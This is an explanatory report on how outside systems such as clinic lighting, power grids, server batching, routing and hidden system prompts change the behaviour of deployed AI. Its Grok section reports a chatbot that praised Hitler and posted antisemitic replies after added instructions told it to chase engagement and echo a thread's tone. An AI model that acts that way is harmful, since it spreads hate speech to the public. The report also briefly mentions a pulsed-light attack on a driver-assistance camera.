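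Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics who used a system that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The developers had designed the system to reject poor photographs, since a guess from a blurred or dark image could miss the disease. But the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

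The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

The developers had specified image quality as an input by setting a threshold for it, but the lighting and the internet connection were outside systems that determined whether a patient got an answer that day. Everyone in the room could see when an image was rejected. This probably protected patients from wrong diagnoses, and it let the researchers respond during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that they changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

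In a later Thai trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the model's accuracy was similar to that of retina specialists, who scored 93.5%, so the model itself was not the obvious weak point. But accuracy figures can leave out the patients whom the surroundings affect. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, cites an earlier survey in which nearly 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results.

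Google's system still rejects many images. It has now screened more than 600,000 people in India, and Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. The system rated 20.9% of them ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rated 13.1% ungradable. Among gradable images, it detected 97.0% of severe cases and graded the rest as moderate, so those patients also got a referral.

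In India, the system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suspect that cloudy lenses in the eye and pupils that did not open fully explain the difference, so lighting may not be the main cause of rejections there. They lacked the photographs of the front of the eye that would have settled the question. Without that evidence, a clinic that wanted fewer rejections would not know whether to darken the room or use more dilating drops.

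### Why a lit sign can look dark

Other devices can also interfere with a sensor directly. One car's radar can pick up another's transmissions, and a jammer can drown out the faint signals that a satellite-navigation receiver needs. Flickering lights are the easiest case to calculate.

Many digital cameras record a scene row by row, from top to bottom, instead of all at once. If a light blinks during the scan, the rows recorded while it is on come out bright and the others dark. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) gives the height of each band, in rows, as

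*w* = (*n* / *T*) × 1 / (2*f*)

where *n* is the number of rows and *f* is the number of blinks per second. The paper calls *T* the exposure time, but the formula works only if *T* is the time the camera takes to scan all *n* rows.

Suppose a camera scans 1,080 rows in 15 milliseconds, and an LED road sign blinks 100 times a second and is off for half of each cycle. The sign is off for 5 milliseconds at a time, a third of the scan time, so each dark band in the picture is 360 rows high. At 1,000 blinks a second, the bands would be 36 rows high.

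A distant sign fits inside a 360-row band. If it occupies 60 rows, the camera scans it in 0.83 milliseconds. In bright daylight each row might collect light for 1 millisecond, so the sign looks completely dark if its LEDs stay off for the combined 1.83 milliseconds. With the LEDs off for 5 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle, the chance of this in any one picture is (5 − 1.83) / 10, or about 32%.

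Taking more pictures may not help. If a sign blinks 100 times a second and a camera takes 25 frames a second, the sign blinks exactly four times between frames, so if it is dark in one frame, it will be dark in the next. Real clocks drift a little, and if the sign blinks 100.1 times a second instead, it will look dark to the camera for about three seconds in every ten. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour covers more than 40 meters in three seconds. At 30 frames a second, a sign blinking exactly 100 times a second would be dark in at most one frame out of three, so software that combined several frames could still read it. A 10-millisecond exposure would also work, because every row of the image would collect light from one full blink, but it would blur moving objects and could overexpose a sunny street.

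A driver may see nothing wrong with the sign. *elaTCSF* (2025), a study of how people perceive flicker, notes that LED lamps can flicker, especially when dimmed, and that current international standards for measuring flicker rely on human sensitivity. A lamp could presumably meet such a standard and still cause problems for a camera.

Recent experiments confirm that cameras pick up flicker in lighting. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) used slight changes in room lighting in a laboratory to leave a readable code in ordinary video. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) aimed pulsed light at a driver-assistance camera and produced glare and a dark band across the road. Both were deliberate tests and neither documents an accident, so the evidence that flicker causes harm is much weaker than the evidence that the mammography update did.

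### Is this only distribution shift?

A skeptic could say that all these cases are just distribution shift, and that the usual remedy is to collect more varied data and monitor for changes. This is fair for much of the evidence. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on images from many hospitals, and that recommendation doesn't depend on the idea of coupling.

But a coupling can cause trouble without any shift in the data, as the slow internet connections in Thailand did.

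The right response to a shift in the data depends on its cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that distinguishes a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images themselves. This is useful because a hospital shouldn't recalibrate a model to cancel out a real rise in cancer. A change in the images could still come from a new scanner, a new setting or a different mix of patients, each of which calls for a different response.

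The coupling view focuses on an outside system that someone can identify and watch. Every mammogram file has a header that records the machine's model and software version, so a program could hold back the AI's results whenever the version changes, before they affect any patient. Monitoring the AI's output reveals a change more slowly. Suppose a clinic screens 60 women a day and the AI normally flags 5% of them, or three. If an update quadrupled that rate, the AI would flag about 12, and staff would notice by the evening. If the update raised the rate only to 6%, the clinic would need to screen about 1,900 women, over more than six weeks, before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

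Watching the header has limits too. A new version number shows that something changed, but most changes may be harmless. Hologic's field for image processing contains up to 145 values in recent versions, and Mackenzie and colleagues found that such fields often come without a key to explain them. Headers can also contain errors. A hospital can watch only the systems it has thought of, so it still needs general checks for shifts in the data to catch problems like Mount Sinai's reversed images.

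The timing of the check also matters, because hospitals sometimes cannot undo a software update that has made an AI less effective. Mackenzie and colleagues therefore want the screening service, its physicists and the manufacturer to work closely together on updates.

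## How do power, network and staffing failures reach a robotaxi fleet?

A robotaxi has no driver, but its operator employs people who respond to its requests for help over a mobile network. The whole fleet shares these people, so if many cars need help at once, they can all end up waiting. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on December 20, 2025, when a power failure switched off traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco.

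Waymo's *remote assistance* service lets a car send a question to an agent when it meets something ambiguous. The agent looks at the scene and replies with information or advice, but cannot steer, and the car can reject the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter (2026) that replies take seconds on average, and that the cars settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. The cars therefore seem to need little help from the agents on an ordinary day.

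### The blackout

The blackout started with a fire in a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation in the Mission district. The building is open to the air, and the utility's consultants found that the weather had made it humid enough inside for water to condense on the back of an insulating board. They blamed the fire on moisture, contamination and contact between the board and a circuit breaker's arm, according to KTVU's *PG&E*. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later at about 130,000 customers, Smart Cities Dive reported. PG&E restored power to the last of them early on December 23 (PG&E, 2025).

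Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which the company published three days after the blackout, reports that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At some of these signals, however, a car requests confirmation from an agent and waits for the answer before proceeding.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the blacked-out area. Around 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because some of its own buildings had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

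During those 11 hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the others, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the total would be less than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings. The cars therefore usually got through, though a stopped car also blocks the traffic behind it.

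*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a city transit vehicle was delayed by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company directly. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls. The Cloudflare outage had similarly locked some customers out of their dashboard when they needed it.

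The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic to make room for other crews. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. One blocked street doesn't contradict that claim about the whole fleet, but dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge Waymo describes.

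### A queue with invented numbers

A staff with plenty of spare capacity can fall behind within minutes. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has 500 cars, and each has a 2% chance of asking for help in any given minute. The mean is 500 × 0.02 = 10 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3. Agents who can answer 30 requests a minute look more than sufficient, since chance alone would push requests above 30 in only about one minute every 37 years.

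Then the power fails, and all the cars start reaching dark traffic signals. If each car's chance of requesting help rises to 9%, the fleet sends 45 requests a minute. The agents still answer 30 a minute, so the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300 / 30 = 10 minutes. If the power returned then and requests fell back to 10 a minute, the agents would need 15 minutes to clear the queue.

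This estimate is too pessimistic for a fleet of fixed size, because a car waiting at one intersection doesn't send requests about the next. If waiting cars send no further requests, the queue levels off at 167 cars. The other 333 then send 333 × 0.09 ≈ 30 requests a minute, which matches the rate at which the agents can answer. A new request waits about five and a half minutes, and a third of the fleet is stopped at any moment. The original estimate is closer if more cars keep driving into the area, or if stopped cars cause jams that lead to new requests.

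Growth can make the problem harder to see. In a larger fleet, random variation in requests is smaller relative to the mean, so an operator can keep the same margin against it (here 6.4 standard deviations) with fewer agents per car, but a shared outage still multiplies requests by 4.5.

| | 500 cars | 5,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests a minute | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation, if independent | 3.1 | 9.9 |
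| Capacity with the same margin | 30 | 163 |
| Requests a minute in a shared outage | 45 | 450 |
| Share of the fleet the agents can keep moving | 67% | 36% |

Waymo treats its real request rates as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can say how close this comes. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it sets staffing from past request rates by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. Such a forecast would account for a Saturday evening rush but not a substation fire. Waymo also has agents at four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if one site goes down, the others take over its work. This backup does little to help when a common-cause failure on the street leaves every car needing an answer at the same time.

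### Too many questions or too few people?

Waymo's explanation concerns how often its cars request confirmation. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), Waymo's lawyer told a January hearing that the company had designed its confirmation rules early on so that the cars would lean toward asking. The lawyer said the rules had worked in smaller outages and that Waymo was now making the cars more decisive.

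Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

In the invented example's terms, Waymo is talking about the 45 and Koopman about the 30, and both can be right. His point about timing is harder for the company to answer, because nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo gave two reasons at a city hearing in March 2026: it had not wanted to cancel trips in progress, and it suspended service around the time it found that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.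 This suggests that Waymo's managers had been waiting for the power to come back. If so, their decision also depended on outside information that was wrong.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith looked at how the cars affected each other, citing photographs of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Somebody has to free the front car first to clear such a jam, which may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent. An agent could promptly answer the third car in line and still leave it stuck. Smith suspected that poor sorting and assigning of requests might have made the delays much longer than the shortage of agents alone would explain. He said he was speculating, and Waymo hasn't published enough to confirm it. The company told the supervisors in March that it had since created a form of triage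 for operational problems.

Tesla's ride service is a rough comparison. Its representative told the January hearing that the blackout had not affected its cars in the city, each of which had a driver behind the wheel. Tesla had an obvious interest in saying so, and its cars may have met fewer dark signals. Still, when every car has its own driver, cars don't have to wait in a shared queue for human help.

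Outside experts disagreed about whether this was foreseeable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called it an edge case and supposed that Waymo had not considered a massive power failure. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, rejected that description, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time". The evidence favors Cummings. Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. In June 2025 the city's dispatchers had also spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals and for cars requesting confirmation but, as far as the public record shows, had not modeled how one car's request could make another car wait.

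### The part played by the mobile network

Several experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with the agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo seemed to agree at first. A spokesperson quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) attributed the delays to the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity". But in its blog post the next day and in its January filing, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention connectivity.

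The later account fits the other evidence somewhat better. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but many cars stopped in traffic lanes. Most of them also eventually drove off by themselves, as expected if the answers were delayed rather than lost. Neither point rules out a weak signal that slowed some of the communication, and Waymo has not explained why it stopped mentioning the issue.

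The timing doesn't settle the question. The outage peaked around 3 p.m., but the requests surged around 5 p.m. Waymo says its cars were meeting more dark signals by the evening. Backup batteries at mobile phone masts could have run down in the meantime. The sun set just before five, and an unlit signal may be harder to recognize at night.

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had stoppages in San Francisco caused by lost connections. In June 2022, nearly 60 of its cars stopped after losing touch with a company server. In August 2023, about ten stopped in the North Beach neighborhood, and Cruise said the crowd at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network. The festival is a clear case of an unmodeled dependency, since thousands of people posting videos in a park had no evident connection with traffic several miles away. City transport and fire officials had already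 reported dozens of robotaxi standstills before the state approved commercial service that month. Cruise lost its permit later in 2023 for a different reason, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

These failures need different fixes. A second mobile carrier might have helped Cruise's cars in North Beach, but it would not have shortened a queue for Waymo's agents. A fallback that starts when the connection drops would not help if the connection works but no agent is free to reply. Aurora has a broader rule for its driverless trucks. If an agent doesn't respond, for whatever reason, the truck must still reach safety, for example by pulling off the freeway. Reaching safety is harder at a crowded city intersection, where a car at the stop line may have to cross before it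 can pull over.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management telling supervisors that cars at dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented example, this brings the 9% back down toward 2%. The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and given its hotline staff more training.

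The blackout mark should work well in another blackout if someone sets it early, but it doesn't help with other kinds of requests. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, closed streets and people directing traffic by hand, and the agents would face the same queue.

Removing a human check may also let some mistakes through, though the check is imperfect. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. A tired agent working through a backlog of 300 requests might well make more of these errors.

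Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. It monitors its agents' workload and, if they have too much to do, can add staff, move work to another center or make fewer robotaxis available. In the example, taking 167 of the 500 cars off the road would reduce requests to the 30 a minute that the agents can answer, whatever caused the surge. The operator has to act early because cars need time to finish their trips and park. On December 20, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

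### What regulators did in 2026

At the January hearing, the judge asked whether even the number of stopped cars was confidential, and Waymo's lawyer said it was. Three weeks later, the company voluntarily published the number. It has not given the city the locations or durations of the stops, which an emergency planner would need to tell whether the cars tended to block particular fire stations or transit lines.

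San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because California reserves that power for the state. The city therefore asked the utilities commission to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. Koopman and Cummings wanted something similar, with extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits, adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area electronically. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations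 establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. A state law had already called for both measures, so the rules were not purely a reaction to the blackout.

The hotline rule addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on the phone but doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request. Electronic orders may also do little for a car that has already stopped. During a fire in Chinatown on the evening of the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold trying to get it moved.

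Other parts of the new rules are more relevant to the queue of requests for remote help. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists training standards for remote staff, mandatory reports of immobilized vehicles, and DMV authority to limit a fleet's size when public safety requires it. To use that authority before an emergency, officials would need to know how many requests a fleet sends on a bad day and how many its agents can answer. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their agents step in.

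## How can the systems that run a model change its answers?

The cars in a robotaxi fleet share a staff of human agents, so one car's question can make another car wait. Users of a language model similarly share its servers, and one user's request can change the wording of another's answer, even though the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, stay the same.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe. The app first adds a *system prompt*, instructions from the developer that the user usually doesn't see. A router then picks one of many servers, which may contain different kinds of chip. The server processes the request in a *batch* with others that arrived at about the same time, because its chips work more efficiently that way. A *compiler*, a program that translates code into machine instructions, has already rearranged the model's arithmetic for speed. The chips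 run this arithmetic to produce a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or a piece of one. A sampling program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats until the recipe is finished.

A fault or a harmless-looking change at any of these stages can alter the recipe.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to a routing error, a misconfigured server and a compiler bug, which overlapped in time.

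The routing error began on August 5. Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share began to climb. InfoQ (2025) reported that it reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The share was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

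The misconfiguration, on August 25, caused servers that use Google's TPU chips to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The compiler bug involved a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's sampling program considers only the most likely tokens, and on TPUs it found them with a fast approximate method. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chips handle those faster. Steps at different precision can rank tokens differently. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.404 and 0.396, a step that works to three decimals ranks the first higher, while one that works to two treats them as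 tied at 0.40. At Anthropic, such mismatches sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

Engineers had added a workaround for one symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug that made the approximate method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

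Anthropic did not report what share of requests the TPU misconfiguration or the compiler bug affected, so nobody outside the company can rank the three problems by how much harm they caused.

### Why it took a month

Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4, 30 days after the error began. Its standard tests had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

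A rough calculation shows that such a test could easily miss misrouting that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouting turns half of the affected answers from right to wrong. The score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error (the typical variation due to chance) of about 1.3 points. The test would need about 40,000 questions for that fall to equal two standard errors.

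At the 16% peak, the same assumptions give a fall of 8 points. A test of 1,000 questions would easily detect this, but only if the questions passed through the faulty router. Anthropic's remedy suggests that its test questions often didn't. The company promised to make its tests more sensitive and also to run them continuously on production systems, which it said should catch problems such as the routing error.

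Complaints were hard to interpret because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If 1,000 people each sent 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests were misrouted independently at random, about 330 people would get at least one bad answer, and nearly all of them would get only one or two. If the routing were completely sticky, eight people would get all the bad answers, 50 each. Those eight would be sure that Claude was broken, while everyone else would see no problem. The actual routing was only partly sticky, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

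Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which, like the permission change behind the Cloudflare outage, seemed unrelated to the model. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

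### How other people's traffic can change a word

The compiler bug depended on batch size, and server load commonly determines how many requests go into a batch. Other people's traffic could therefore have affected whether a given request triggered the bug. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the post-mortem suggests it did so deliberately.

Batch size can change an answer even when nothing is broken. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in September 2025, gives an extreme case:

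(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰, so it disappears before the subtraction.

A language model scores each possible next token by adding up many products. When a server is busy and the batch is large, each of the chip's *cores* (its separate processing units) can compute a whole sum alone. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum between several cores and combine their partial results. Splitting the sums is faster, but it changes the order of the additions.

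The order in which a chip adds numbers can change a model's answer, because the chip may round after each addition. As an invented example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and the model picks the word with the higher score. Word A's score is the sum of 12.3 and seven terms of 0.04, and word B's score is 12.4. If the chip starts with 12.3, each addition of 0.04 gives 12.34, which rounds back to 12.3, so the model picks B. If the chip adds the small terms first, they total 0.28, and adding 12.3 gives 12.58, which rounds to 12.6, so the model picks A.

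| How the chip adds up word A's score | Partial results | Word A | Word B | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core, left to right | 12.3 after every addition | 12.3 | 12.4 | B |
| Two cores, four terms each | 12.3 and 0.16 | 12.5 | 12.4 | A |

A single core loses every 0.04 because 12.34 rounds back to 12.3. With two cores, the second first adds four small terms together, and their total of 0.16 is large enough to change the rounded result. Real chips generally lose much less to rounding, so the order of addition affects the model's choice of word only when two words are almost tied. But the model chooses each word based on the words before it, so after one different word, the rest of the answer may also differ.

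To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, with the *temperature* set to zero. At that setting the sampling program always picks the most likely token, so in theory all the answers should have matched. Instead there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The other differences came later in the text.

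Thinking Machines Lab found that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, so these differences do not come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed. A server would also give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But one user controls only one request in the set, and from that user's point of view "the other concurrent users are not an 'input' to the system", which is almost word for word the definition of an unmodeled coupling.

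The fix was to rewrite the three operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the rewritten operations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on a first version of the fix and 42 seconds on an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

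Most users will never need a model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. The experiment measured whether answers differed and did not test whether any got worse. Repeatable answers matter more to someone investigating a failure, because a bad answer that appeared on a busy afternoon may not reappear when an engineer sends the same prompt at night.

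Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to generate answers, and another adjusts the model's weights based on how those answers score. If the two programs round differently, the model is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model. In one run by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. They did not collapse when the researchers either applied a standard statistical correction or made the two programs' arithmetic match exactly.

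### Instructions the user never sees

Complaints about Claude Code started again in March 2026. This time the servers were working properly, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to the software between the user and the model. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which is good evidence that the weights did not cause the problems.

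On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to shorten long waits that made the program look frozen. Users disliked the result, and the company reversed the change a month later.

On April 16, Anthropic's engineers added a line to the system prompt to make the newest model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. It limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the added line in place. The company deleted the line on April 20.

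The remaining fault was a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. From March 26, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Staff struggled to reproduce the problem because of two unrelated changes, one of which hid the bug in most sessions.

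The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic later gave it to Opus 4.7, along with the other repositories needed to understand it, and the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. A single bug is weak evidence, but it makes sense that a reviewer who can see only one side of a connection will miss what happens on the other. Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories.

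### Grok's extremist posts

The best-known failure blamed on added instructions involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot unexpectedly added outdated instructions to its prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions separately and blamed three lines, which told the bot to speak bluntly and not worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core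 values and to echo hate speech already in a thread.

If that is right, the update made Grok's answers depend on instructions its developers thought they had retired and on the tone of whatever strangers had posted in the thread.

Outside researchers doubted that instructions alone could have caused Grok's behavior. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, was interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* before xAI published its full account. He thought a change in training was more likely, and said that a company relying on one system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, argued in a CNN story carried by KEYT that a model can talk about conspiracy theories only if its training data contained them.

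Riedl's point is surely correct, and it explains why Grok could write such posts, but not why it started on July 8. A sudden start fits a sudden change, though xAI's upstream update was not the only candidate. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line after the incident, but the revised prompt quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* contains it again, now with a demand for empirical evidence, so xAI evidently didn't regard the line as the main cause.

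Messing's objection is harder to dismiss. Even if the outdated instructions triggered Grok's posts, a model with more robust training might have resisted them, or a hate speech filter might have blocked the posts. xAI's tests of individual lines are the most direct evidence for its account, but its statement gives no figures, and The Decoder notes that the company has disclosed little about Grok's training. The upstream change was probably the trigger, but how much of the failure was due to the model itself is still unknown.

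xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts two months earlier, after what it called an unauthorized change had the bot bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions a company means to use, but not necessarily the ones an upstream program adds.

### How often is machine learning the cause?

In *How ML Breaks*, Google engineers Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to review outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They found that most were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being spread across many computers.

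Chip Huyen's lecture notes, *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), report that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36 (37.5%) that did. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by another Google engineer about the same review, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30%, with 40% inherent to distributed systems. The 37.5% and 30% figures may reflect looser and stricter definitions of an ML failure. By either figure, a team that examined only the model would have missed the cause of most failures.

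Not all of the 60 failures were unmodeled couplings. Huyen's examples include a scheduler making a mistake and a program joining data incorrectly, which may be ordinary bugs inside the pipeline. McGlohon lists poorly checked releases, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems, and only the last clearly fits the definition. The published figures don't show how many outages were of that kind.

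Huyen expected the share of failures specific to machine learning to grow as the surrounding tools matured. This may not have happened so far with language models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the primary cause in the company's language model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 high-impact incidents in systems that run language models, and based its statistics on the latest three months to keep them current.

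Counts like these tend to leave out silent failures. Anthropic's routing error affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests in its first 24 days, and it might never have appeared in such a count if the load-balancing change had not made it worse.

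## What changes when the AI system is an agent?

The faults in Claude and Grok changed what the models wrote. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps, calling tools such as search, code or email. It chooses what to read next and can change things it or others will read later, so its designers cannot list all its inputs.

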